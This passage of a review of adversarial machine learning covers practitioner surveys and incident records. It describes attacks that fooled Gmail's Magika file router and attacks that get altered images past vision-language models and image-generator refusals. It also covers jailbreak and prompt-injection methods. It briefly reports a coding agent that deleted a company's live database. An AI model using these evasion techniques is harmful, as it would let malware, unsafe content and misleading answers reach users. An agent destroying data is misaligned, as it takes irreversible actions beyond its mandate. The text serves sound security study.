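Evtimov and colleagues did not name the product or count its weaknesses. They also carried out the attacks themselves, so their view of which attacks are likely is expert judgement rather than a record of what criminals did.

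### What practitioners report

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and asked which attack on machine learning would harm each one most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, possibly because none of the organisations made things like cars or drones. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with malware and fraudulent emails.

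Yet 22 of the 25 organisations that answered the question said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Their security engineers mostly had no way to detect attacks on those models, so they could be under attack without knowing it.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented an AI system at their organisation. When asked for details, nine gave answers too vague to classify, six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems, three described evasion and two described poisoning.

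One of the three evasion reports was about people who sent spam to improve their chances in a job search. The other two involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and those respondents doubted that anybody had caused the errors on purpose. Another participant, answering a different question, described users who tested comments to learn what would trigger a spam or abuse filter and then told others how to avoid it. That is also evasion of a learned model, but the researchers did not count it among the three.

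Participants who thought evasion was irrelevant to them most often said that an attacker could not reach the model's inputs (11 answers) or that the attack did not fit their use of AI (10). Seven doubted that anyone would have a motive. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers had contacted many of them through online groups, so the results may not hold for the industry as a whole.

Practitioners' priorities seem to have changed little since. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. It also warns that attacks on machine learning systems are much more common than many practitioners realise.

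### Incident records

Public records contain few adversarial examples. The Next Web's *Adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb, but no one cares* (2021) found no entries about adversarial attacks among the more than 145,000 in the US National Vulnerability Database, and none among the reports on HackerOne, which companies use to pay people for finding security flaws. But these sources mainly record faults that a programmer can find and repair in particular pieces of software, and a model's tendency to misread altered images doesn't come from a faulty line of code that someone could report.

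The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI. In August 2022 it held over 1,600 reports, and Apruzzese and colleagues found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". By March 2026 the database had grown to 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

Larger collections of incidents are not necessarily more informative about evasion. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 7,714 incidents involving language models. About 95% of the 6,639 with usable labels came from databases of software vulnerabilities, so these incidents are mostly programming flaws rather than actual attacks.

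*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) collects 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 about AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as deleting files or sending payments. Seventy-two of the incidents caused real-world harm, and 62 of those involved no attacker. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. The collection also includes demonstrations on commercial products. It covers only cases where an agent took an action, so it excludes attacks such as a spam message that got past a filter.

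The shortage of recorded attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that collections of public reports suffer from reporting bias. There were still no practical standards for reporting AI security incidents when *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to classify them. For manipulated inputs, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that organisations have no clear way to detect an incident or trace who was responsible.

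How much we can infer from the lack of reported attacks also depends on the attacker's aim. An advertiser who alters a picture to evade detection still has to show it to the public, where researchers can find it even if every detector missed it. A spy who gets a malicious file past a scanner has good reason to keep it hidden, and the scanner will have recorded the file as harmless.

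## Have newer AI systems made the threat practical?

In the 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asked "Do we have real attacks yet?" and set three criteria: the work should contain new ideas, attack a real system and assume a realistic threat model. Several well-known attacks failed at least one. Since then, AI models have come into use for tasks that give an attacker more to gain, such as sorting email attachments for malware scanners, checking facts on social networks and recommending products. A 2025 attack on Gmail, which Carlini helped carry out, and a 2026 attack on leading vision-language models come much closer to meeting all three criteria.

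### The file router in Gmail

Running every advanced malware scanner on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail first does a quick check for known malware. If that finds nothing, other software identifies the file type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs. Magika, a small neural network that Google has published for anyone to download, did part of this sorting.

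In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, which identifies file types, instead of the malware scanners that then check the files. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another kind of file, the PDF goes to a scanner that does not specialise in PDFs and may miss the malware.

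Fooling the router was easier than fooling a scanner because the attacker did not have to disguise malicious behaviour, which takes skill and work. A PDF scanner checks for signs of that behaviour, but the router only identifies the file type, so the malicious part can stay as it was. Magika also reads just 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, however large the file is. Most file formats leave room there for bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as comments. Magika's developers had trained it to be accurate on ordinary files and acknowledged that they had not designed it to resist attack.

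Bytes are whole numbers, so an attacker can't shift them all by a tiny amount as in a photograph. Nasr and colleagues used the gradient to find the bytes that mattered most, tried replacements and kept whichever helped most. On 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika could recognise, changing five bytes misled it in 90% of cases. But some of those changes could have broken the file. When the researchers changed only bytes that a file could do without, in seven common formats, they needed 13 bytes to reach 90%. Thirteen bytes is less than 1% of what Magika reads. With no limit on the number of changes, the attack succeeded on every format.

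The 90% success rate is for misleading Magika alone, and the paper describes only one success against Gmail as a whole. The researchers took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect and altered it to mislead both Magika and conventional file-type checks. They also had to remove its ".pdf" extension, because Gmail seemed to send any file with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail then delivered the file to another of their accounts. A recipient might not open a file without an extension, although this one opened normally on one version of Linux.

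One delivered file proves that the whole chain can fail, but it doesn't show how often that happens. It is still stronger evidence than Papernot and colleagues' attacks on Amazon and Google services, because nobody was relying on the answers in those attacks.

### How much depended on the published weights

The attackers had Magika's exact weights because Gmail was using the version Google had published. Nasr and colleagues then measured how much harder the attack becomes when the model in use is private.

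| Model under attack | What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published Magika | Its exact weights | 5 | 90% |
| Published Magika, and the file must still work | Its exact weights | 13 | 90% |
| Private retrained copy | One substitute | 10 | 35% |
| Redesigned private model | 512 substitutes | 50 | 20% |

Retraining Magika from a new random starting point cut the attack's success rate to 35%, but only against an attacker with a single substitute model. When the researchers trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once, the attack became almost as effective as one on the target itself. Keeping secret exactly which bytes the model reads helped at first, but with enough substitutes the success rate passed 90% again. Adversarial training protected the model only up to the number of changed bytes used in training. It also lowered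 accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the researchers trained against 10-byte changes, and to below 90% for 15-byte changes.

The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally applies at least ten. Full encryption would make the bytes look random, leaving the model no patterns to learn, but one round preserves enough structure for the model to recognise file types. An attacker without the key cannot reproduce the scrambled input, so testing an attack on a substitute model trained with another key is a poor way to predict whether it will fool the real one. The extra step takes less than a microsecond per file.

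Malware authors have no reason to stop at 50 altered bytes, so the fall from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 is weaker protection than it looks. As Nasr and colleagues point out, a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it works. Their redesigned model still makes mistakes when many bytes are changed at random, and an attacker who can query it directly does better than one who relies on substitutes. The redesign removed the advantage that publication had given attackers, but it did not make the model robust.

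Before the redesign, a determined attacker could probably have succeeded without the published weights, but it would have taken more work. Nasr and colleagues collected about 20 million files to train their substitute models.

### Pictures that mislead trusted models

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. People now ask such models whether a news photograph is genuine or which of two products to buy. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue that users' trust in these answers gives attackers something new to exploit. An attacker alters a picture so that the model answers confidently, as it normally would, but about a different picture. They call this authority laundering, because the attacker's falsehood reaches the user as the model's own assessment.

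The attack works on the part of the model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. The attacker starts from a source picture $x$, which people will see, and chooses a target $t$, which the model should respond to instead:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{k} \mathrm{sim}\big(f_k(x+\delta),\, f_k(t)\big)$$

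Here each $f_k$ is a public image model from the CLIP family, "sim" measures how similar two embeddings are, and $\varepsilon$ was usually 8 brightness levels. The attacker then shows the altered picture to a commercial model and relies on the attack transferring. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used only existing techniques. Projected gradient descent and attacking several substitute models at once were both about a decade old, so a more inventive attacker should do at least as well.

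In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which the attacker's change had to be undetectable, and found none. Authority laundering comes close, because the person the attacker wants to deceive sees the same picture as the model. In one demonstration, a user posts a photograph of a death cap, a deadly mushroom, and recommends it for soup. Another user asks Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, whether this is good advice. Grok endorses the recommendation because the attacker has altered the photograph to resemble an edible oyster mushroom in the model's embedding. An obvious alteration would warn the reader, and a photograph of a real oyster mushroom would not lead anyone to pick a death cap.

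The attacker chooses the source picture, so this is still not the small-perturbation setting. Gilmer and colleagues would call the altered photograph a "non-suspicious input", meaning that it has to look genuine to people who have no original to compare it with.

The table shows the tests that Zhang and colleagues ran on larger sets of pictures.

| Attacker's aim | Models tested | Success |
|---|---|---|
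| Model fails to recognise a public figure | 4 | 84–96% |
| Model names the public figure the attacker chose | 4 | 22–54% |
| Image generator accepts an explicit picture for editing | 3 | 70–100% |
| Image generator accepts a picture of a protected public figure | 1 | 86% |
| Model calls a genuine historical photograph fake | 6 | 38–100% |

The researchers ran the recognition tests on Grok 4.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refuse to identify people in pictures. They altered photographs of ten public figures to make the models mistake each person for each of the other nine. Hiding a person's identity was much easier than making the models see a chosen person instead. Claude Opus 4.6 was also absent from the image-generation tests. In the test with historical photographs, it was the hardest of the six models to fool. It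 was fooled in 37.5% of cases, compared with 67.5% for GPT-5.4.

Those historical photographs are weaker evidence than the others. The researchers altered them towards the phrase "fake news" and counted a success when the model judged the picture fake. But the pictures really had been altered, and the models could identify the altered copy in a side-by-side comparison. Some of the "fake" verdicts may therefore have been correct responses to visible noise rather than effects of the target phrase. Altering the same photographs towards an unrelated target would help separate the two explanations.

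In the image-generation tests, the systems refused all the unaltered pictures but accepted most of the altered ones, and their output still showed the original explicit content or a recognisable version of the public figure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the part of the system that accepts or refuses requests relies on the misleading embedding, while the part that draws the result follows the visible picture. The change can be visible because the attacker only needs the content to survive. Cruder disguises could therefore also work, as they did for sellers of illicit advertising who rotated their pictures or covered parts of them.

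A dishonest seller has a clearer financial motive. All six models recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one, but switched to the cheaper watch after the researchers altered its picture to resemble a Rolex. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies a similar attack by a merchant on shopping agents, which buy things on a user's behalf. It assumes the merchant knows the layout of the page the agent will see, and describes its setting as a controlled benchmark, not a claim about live services.

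### Limits of the attack

An attacker who could make the model treat an altered image as any other picture would still get only honest answers about that picture. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a rumour that Elon Musk has died. No picture will make a model with access to the news confirm this when a user asks who died today. The attacker can instead post an image of a headline about a dead billionaire, altered so that the model treats it as a photograph of Musk, with the question "who is it?" The model names Musk, and the headline makes the answer misleading, but this works only if the attacker also writes the question.

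Text in the picture also hinders attacks, because the models read it well. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. They had to alter the whole screenshot, and even then the attack failed if the user asked what the article said about the person. Attacks on pictures of medicine boxes, which carry their names in large print, needed changes of up to 32 brightness levels.

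Long answers can also reveal the attack. When asked whether a painkiller was safe in pregnancy, Grok wrongly warned against it, but then named the acne medicine that the attacker had used as the target. A careful viewer can also notice some of the changes at 8 levels, especially in sharp pictures. At 4 levels, the attack almost never made a model name the chosen public figure, although it still made most models respond unfavorably to an Apple Watch when the researchers altered its picture to resemble a toy made of sweets.

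An attacker can compensate for a low success rate by testing pictures privately before posting one. If each new picture had an independent 22% chance of working, the attacker would need to test between four and five on average. Real attempts are not independent, since some pairs of source and target are much harder than others, but the attacker can choose an easy pair.

The study measured only how models responded, so it does not show how many users would notice the alteration, believe the answer or act on it. Zhang and colleagues do not report that anyone outside the research had used the attack, and they discuss what platforms should do "if" such attacks start to appear. They told xAI, the company behind Grok, about the problem in February 2026 and had received no reply when they published.

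### Tests on later models

Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger transfer attack on models available in August 2026. They altered 1,000 pictures by up to 16 levels, twice the limit Zhang and colleagues usually used, and asked each model for a short description. An attack counted as a success if another language model judged that the description matched the attacker's target. The table compares the new attack with MPCAttack, an earlier one from the same year.

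| Target model | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The newer GPT and Claude models resisted the same attack better than their predecessors, while the newer Gemini model did slightly worse. But attacks improved faster than models, so in all three families the new attack worked better on the newer model than the earlier attack had on the older one. Compressing or filtering the pictures first reduced the new attack's average success rate on six slightly older models from 85.5% to between 58.7% and 80.3%, depending on the method.

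These rates depend heavily on the size of the change. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their attack on six commercial models. Its average success rate fell from 81.4% at 16 levels to 67.3% at 12 and 47.7% at 8. An older attack's rate fell from 39.7% to 12.2% over the same range. Reported rates above 80% therefore come from larger changes, which people are more likely to notice.

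Nie and colleagues also tested a practical task, deciding whether a picture contains violence, sexual content or other unsafe material. The attack cut the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Letting a model reason for longer before answering did not reliably help, since extra reasoning is of little use when it starts from a mistaken impression of the picture. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with a lot of it.

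Attackers seem to gain little from being able to query the target model. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report success rates of up to 97% when their attack could query the target while preparing a picture, and up to 93% when it could not. They attacked GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these three studies tested GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

### Attacks on a chatbot's rules

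Authority laundering changes what a model responds to but leaves its rules intact. In a jailbreak, the attacker gets the model to break its rules, for example by having it explain how to commit a crime. Optimised jailbreaks drew wide attention in 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues searched for a string of characters that would make a chatbot comply with a request when added to the end of it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues optimised the pixels of an image for a similar purpose. Nasr and colleagues later adapted the string-search method for the attack on Gmail.

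Optimised jailbreaks transfer less reliably than misleading pictures do. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares attacks on several chatbots. One optimised text attack, DSN, succeeded in 88% of attempts on GPT-3.5, 11% on GPT-4o and fewer than 2% on Claude Sonnet 4. The newer chatbots are still not immune. Another attack in the same comparison succeeded on 12% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the first attempt and 44% with repeated attempts.

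The pattern for images is similar. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, reports that optimised images nearly doubled the number of harmful answers from BLIP-2, a model used by researchers and developers rather than a leading commercial chatbot. Zhang and colleagues also note that image-based jailbreaks transfer unreliably between models. They suggest that misleading images transfer better because many models share basic ways of representing images.

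Jailbreakers have alternatives that need no gradient. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* includes families of attacks built from text templates, such as asking the model to play a character. *PHANTOM* (2026), a collection of image-based attacks, reports that the most widely effective method was MML, which disguises a request and splits it between a picture and the accompanying text. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 largely resisted MML but were particularly vulnerable to BAP, which does optimise the image and succeeded about 30% to 50% of the time. A jailbreaker may therefore do better by trying several methods than by perfecting one.

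In prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a document. Sood (2026), in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG, and AI fell for it*, reports that instructions researchers hid in an image file could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. Because language models are built to follow written instructions, an attacker can do with ordinary sentences what once required a computed perturbation.

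### Does the old economic objection return?

In jailbreaks and prompt injection, a person writing prompts by hand can often compete with an optimised attack. Crude methods also remain an option against machines that act in the physical world. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* ("One cloudy spot on the camera, and an AI robot grabs a knife"), reports on tests of five AI systems for robots, in which even the most cautious system could not fully withstand visual tricks.

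Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle, however. Nie and colleagues found that two earlier attacks on vision-language models took about 79 and 283 seconds per picture on a single gaming graphics card. Several research groups have published their code. For an attacker who needs a few good pictures, most of the effort goes into choosing a source and target that work.

For Gmail, the answer is uncertain. Nasr and colleagues compare changing 13 bytes with the help of a free model to hiding a program's behaviour from a good scanner, and changing the bytes may well be less work. They do not compare it with avoiding the scanner altogether, such as by persuading the victim to download a file from a website. The attacker also still needed malware that the first check would not recognise.

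The objection is weakest for authority laundering, at least when the aim is to deceive a person who can see the picture. Most of the simple tricks that defeat content filters would not work, because rotating the photograph of the death cap or covering half of it would make the reader suspicious. A forged screenshot of a chatbot's answer would be even easier to produce, but a reader could expose it by asking the chatbot. If the picture itself is adversarial, a reader who checks this way may get the false answer from the chatbot.

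## What were the first explanations of why they exist?

How long adversarial examples will remain a threat depends partly on what causes them. If the cause is how developers train models, better training could remove it. If the cause is the geometry of inputs with thousands of values, every model will share the weakness and defenders will have to plan around it. A good explanation also has to account for why random noise is much less effective at fooling models, and why adversarial examples made for one model often fool others.

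### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" scattered through the space of possible images. The pockets would be so small that an ordinary test image almost never falls into one, but so numerous that every image has one nearby. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which can be written as fractions. A number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, yet there are rational numbers as close to it as anyone likes.

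*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turned this comparison into a toy classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones. It classifies every irrational number correctly but every rational number incorrectly. Its test error on random numbers is therefore zero, yet an attacker can always make it fail with an arbitrarily small change. But Tanay and Griffin saw no reason why training should produce such a strange rule.

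Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper limits on how much each of eight layers in AlexNet, a deep network, could magnify a change to its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, large enough to allow sudden jumps in the network's output. They stressed that this is only a ceiling, and that a high ceiling does not prove that adversarial examples exist.

Pockets would explain why random noise is so harmless, since it would rarely land in one. Transfer is much harder to explain, because if every network had its own scattered pockets, there would be no particular reason to expect an image in one network's pocket to be in another's. Yet when Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool a linear classifier, 35.9% of the altered digits also fooled a network with two hidden layers. Random noise of the same size never fooled that network.

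Goodfellow and colleagues found that different models tend to make the same mistake. They altered digits to fool a deep network and showed them to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% if they had picked among the nine wrong labels at random. An attack on the averaged output of twelve separately trained networks still caused errors on 91.1% of digits, although averaging should have cancelled out the quirks of individual networks. When the researchers moved an image steadily along the attack direction, the wrong label persisted over a long stretch, which suggests that adversarial examples are not confined to tiny pockets.

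### Models that are too linear

Szegedy's group had suspected that deep networks were too irregular. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they were too linear. Their argument starts with a linear score like the toy malware scanner's. An attacker shifts it furthest by changing every input value by the full $\varepsilon$, with signs aligned to the weights so that all the contributions add up. With $n$ inputs and weights $w_i$, the shift is

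$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

Adding more inputs leaves the max norm of the perturbation at $\varepsilon$ but makes the sum larger.

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The table shows both shifts when all weights have size 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The larger input is a standard colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

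| Number of inputs | Aligned shift | Typical random shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 150,528 | 1,505 | 3.9 |

The aligned change is 10 times as effective as random noise in the first case and 388 times as effective in the second.

Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, though the networks as a whole are not linear. A common part, the rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The fast gradient sign method assumes that the loss changes linearly with the input, and its success suggests that the networks are close to linear for small changes to the input.

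This account also offers a reason for transfer. A perturbation only has to point roughly along a model's gradient, and models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested the idea with a perturbation computed without a model. They shifted handwritten 3s and 7s along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. People could still read the digits, but a linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% and a deep network's from 99.3% to 43%. The accuracy of a convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters, fell less, from 99.9% to 76%.

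Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training a network on random noise barely helped. That network still misclassified 86.2% of altered digits, compared with 17.9% for one trained on adversarial examples. If random changes mostly cancel out, training on them would do little to prepare a network for changes that add up.

On this view, the weakness might be fixable because it comes from a design choice. Unlike a purely linear model, a network with a hidden layer can in principle give the same answer for all images close to a given training image. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a less linear design, the radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a learned reference point. It misclassified 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on ordinary digits. They also built deeper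 networks along similar lines, but every one that resisted the attack had a high error rate even on its training data.

### The objection from the size of the score

Tanay and Griffin replied that a shift of 1,505 means little unless we know how large the ordinary scores are. If an image gains pixels while its content and the weights stay similar, the ordinary score also grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to the score.

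They tested this by enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of pixels by 51. A linear classifier had a test error of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed a Euclidean change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, both changes come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions gave the attacker no advantage.

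Enlarging a picture is a favourable test for their argument, because the new pixels repeat the information in the old ones, so the useful part of the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels. If the added inputs carried little information about the right answer but still had sizeable weights, they would make an attack easier. The experiment therefore shows that high dimension doesn't always make a linear model more vulnerable, but it doesn't show that it never does.

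A second example, from Tanay and Griffin, is a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs that has no adversarial examples in the narrow sense. They made images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the 5,000 pixels on the right about equally. If those weights are all 1, a black half scores 0, a white half scores 5,000 and the boundary lies at 2,500. Changing every pixel by 0.01 moves the score by only 50. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, and a person would then be unsure of the class too.

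They also noticed that the two kinds of perturbation Goodfellow and colleagues had published look different. The perturbation for the linear digit classifier was plainly visible and resembled an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted. The one for the deep network that labelled photographs was faint and looked like random noise. The linear explanation did not account for this difference.

### A boundary tilted towards the data

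Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples appear when the boundary between two classes lies close to the data. Real images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so they occupy roughly a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes on this sheet correctly and still run almost parallel to the sheet, which keeps it close to the images.

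A two-dimensional drawing shows how. The cats and dogs are points close to a horizontal line with zero marked in the middle. The cats are at least one unit to the left of zero, the dogs are at least one unit to the right, and no point is more than 0.001 units above or below the line. A vertical boundary through zero separates the classes, and the nearest cat has to move about one unit to cross it. Rotating the boundary about zero until it is almost horizontal, rising only 0.01 units for each unit to the right, leaves all the cats above it and all the dogs below it, so the test error is still zero. But the nearest cat now has to move only about 0.01 units, almost straight down, to be labelled a dog.

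Moving the cat down puts it in a part of the sheet of paper where there are no real animals, so ordinary test data never reveal the problem. In two dimensions, random noise would often push the cat across the tilted boundary too, but in thousands of dimensions, it rarely points towards the boundary.

Tilting the boundary barely reduces accuracy if the data vary little enough in the direction of the tilt. In one calculation, Tanay and Griffin assumed bell-shaped data with a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other. Rotating the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed the label of only 0.2% of the data, but the typical distance to the boundary shrank to about a sixth of its original value.

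They blamed the tilt on overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training examples. To show this, they replaced 5% of their black-and-white images with pure noise, so that no general rule could classify every image. The usual remedy for overfitting is regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting individual examples too closely. The regularised classifier stayed within 3 degrees of the line joining the two class averages, while the unregularised one tilted 87 degrees away to fit every training image, including the noise. A barely visible, noise-like change was then enough to make the tilted classifier misclassify an image, as happens with deep networks, even though the model was linear.

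Better regularisation could cure deep networks if they suffer from the same fault, but Tanay and Griffin found that it helped only when the classifier worked directly on the pixels. When they rescaled the data so that it varied equally in every direction, the classifier got only 1.5% of ordinary test digits wrong, but a change of about $10^{-18}$ could alter its answer. The layers of a deep network also transform the pixels, and the researchers did not know whether such networks could be regularised effectively.

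Transfer is hard to reconcile with the overfitting part of the theory. Networks trained on different images should learn different accidental patterns, and their boundaries should tilt in different directions, yet Szegedy and colleagues had found transfer between networks with no training images in common. The geometric part does not depend on overfitting. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes another way a boundary can end up too close to the training images. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, that image has little further influence on training, so there is little to push the boundary further away.

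Later researchers continued to explain adversarial examples geometrically. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasised that when data lie on a thin sheet in a high-dimensional space, an attacker can try many directions off the sheet. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt in the decision boundary.

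### Random noise and the worst case

In both the linear and the tilted pictures, the boundary is nearly flat close to the data. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much random noise it takes to cross such a boundary. If the input has $d$ values, a step of length 1 in a random direction typically moves it only $1/\sqrt{d}$ towards the boundary, because the step is spread over all $d$ dimensions. The noise therefore has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest designed change that crosses the boundary. For the standard colour image, this factor is 388, the same as in the linear example.

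They also considered an attacker who can use only $m$ randomly chosen directions but may combine them in the most harmful way. This attacker needs a change of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} \times r$$

A change limited to 1% of the dimensions has to be only 10 times the minimum, which on a photograph may still be too small to see. Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each, and the average result was always within 10% of the prediction. When they hid faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a picture, a network labelled it a pineapple.

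The close match suggests that the boundaries are almost flat near ordinary images. But the formula takes the distance $r$ as given, so it explains the gap between random and designed changes without explaining why the boundary is so near.

Random noise is a poor way for a company to test its own model for adversarial examples. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found small adversarial perturbations for 94.2% of the ImageNet pictures they gave to a standard network. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations of each vulnerable picture, up to ten times as large as the adversarial one, and only 2.5% of the pictures were ever misclassified.

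### How many directions work?

The gradient gives an attacker one good direction, but Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know how many independent ones there are. They looked for directions at right angles to one another, each of which causes an error on its own. Let $\alpha$ be the share of each step that has to point along the gradient. The largest possible number of such directions, with $d$ inputs, is

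$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\; d\right)$$

If the boundary is flat and 1 unit away, an attacker who may move 5 units needs each step to go only 1 unit towards it, which allows 25 directions. A limit of 2.5 units would allow only 6.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the number of adversarial directions for handwritten digits, using pairs of networks. They designed perturbations for the first network and tested them on the second. They also tested random mixtures of the directions they had found.

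| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fool the first network | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fool the second | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures that fool the first network | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fool the second | 89% | 63% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, since almost any mixture of the directions worked. The region still spans only a few of a digit image's 784 dimensions, which is why random noise usually misses it. The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from the simpler, fully connected networks. The pair of convolutional networks, which are closer to what developers use for images, shared only about two.

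The perturbations could also be large, up to a Euclidean distance of 5, while the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's lecture were 2.83 apart. Smaller perturbations would leave fewer adversarial directions. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by some of the same researchers, extended the method to the max norm.

Adversarial examples transfer between models because different models' decision boundaries lie close together. In the most harmful direction, one digit-recognition network's boundary was 1.64 units from the image on average, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first. An attacker who changes the image slightly more than needed to fool the first network will therefore usually fool the second too. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap only to 0.63 units.

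However, models do not have to agree in this way. Tramèr and colleagues altered their images of 3s and 7s so that two central pixels had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. Neither pixel is informative alone, so a linear model did not use this pattern, while a model that could multiply pixels together relied on it. Both models were still easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer fooled the other, whereas more than 60% had transferred before the change.

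*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar count of free directions to explain attacks that change a few pixels by a lot. A network with ten classes produces ten scores. Wherever the network is linear, freely adjusting about ten pixels is enough to set all ten scores. The attacker can adjust the same pixels again each time the image enters a new linear region. On handwritten digits, changing the same 11 pixels of an image in different ways made the network classify it as any other digit. The analysis lets pixels take any value, including ones that no real image could contain.

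Researchers have still not settled on one explanation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the origins of adversarial examples "mysterious" and propose almost the reverse of the pocket hypothesis. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network classified the image as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence. They then counted the independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, there were about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If the images that a network confidently classifies as cats extend in almost every direction, a picture of a dog is bound to be close to one of them.

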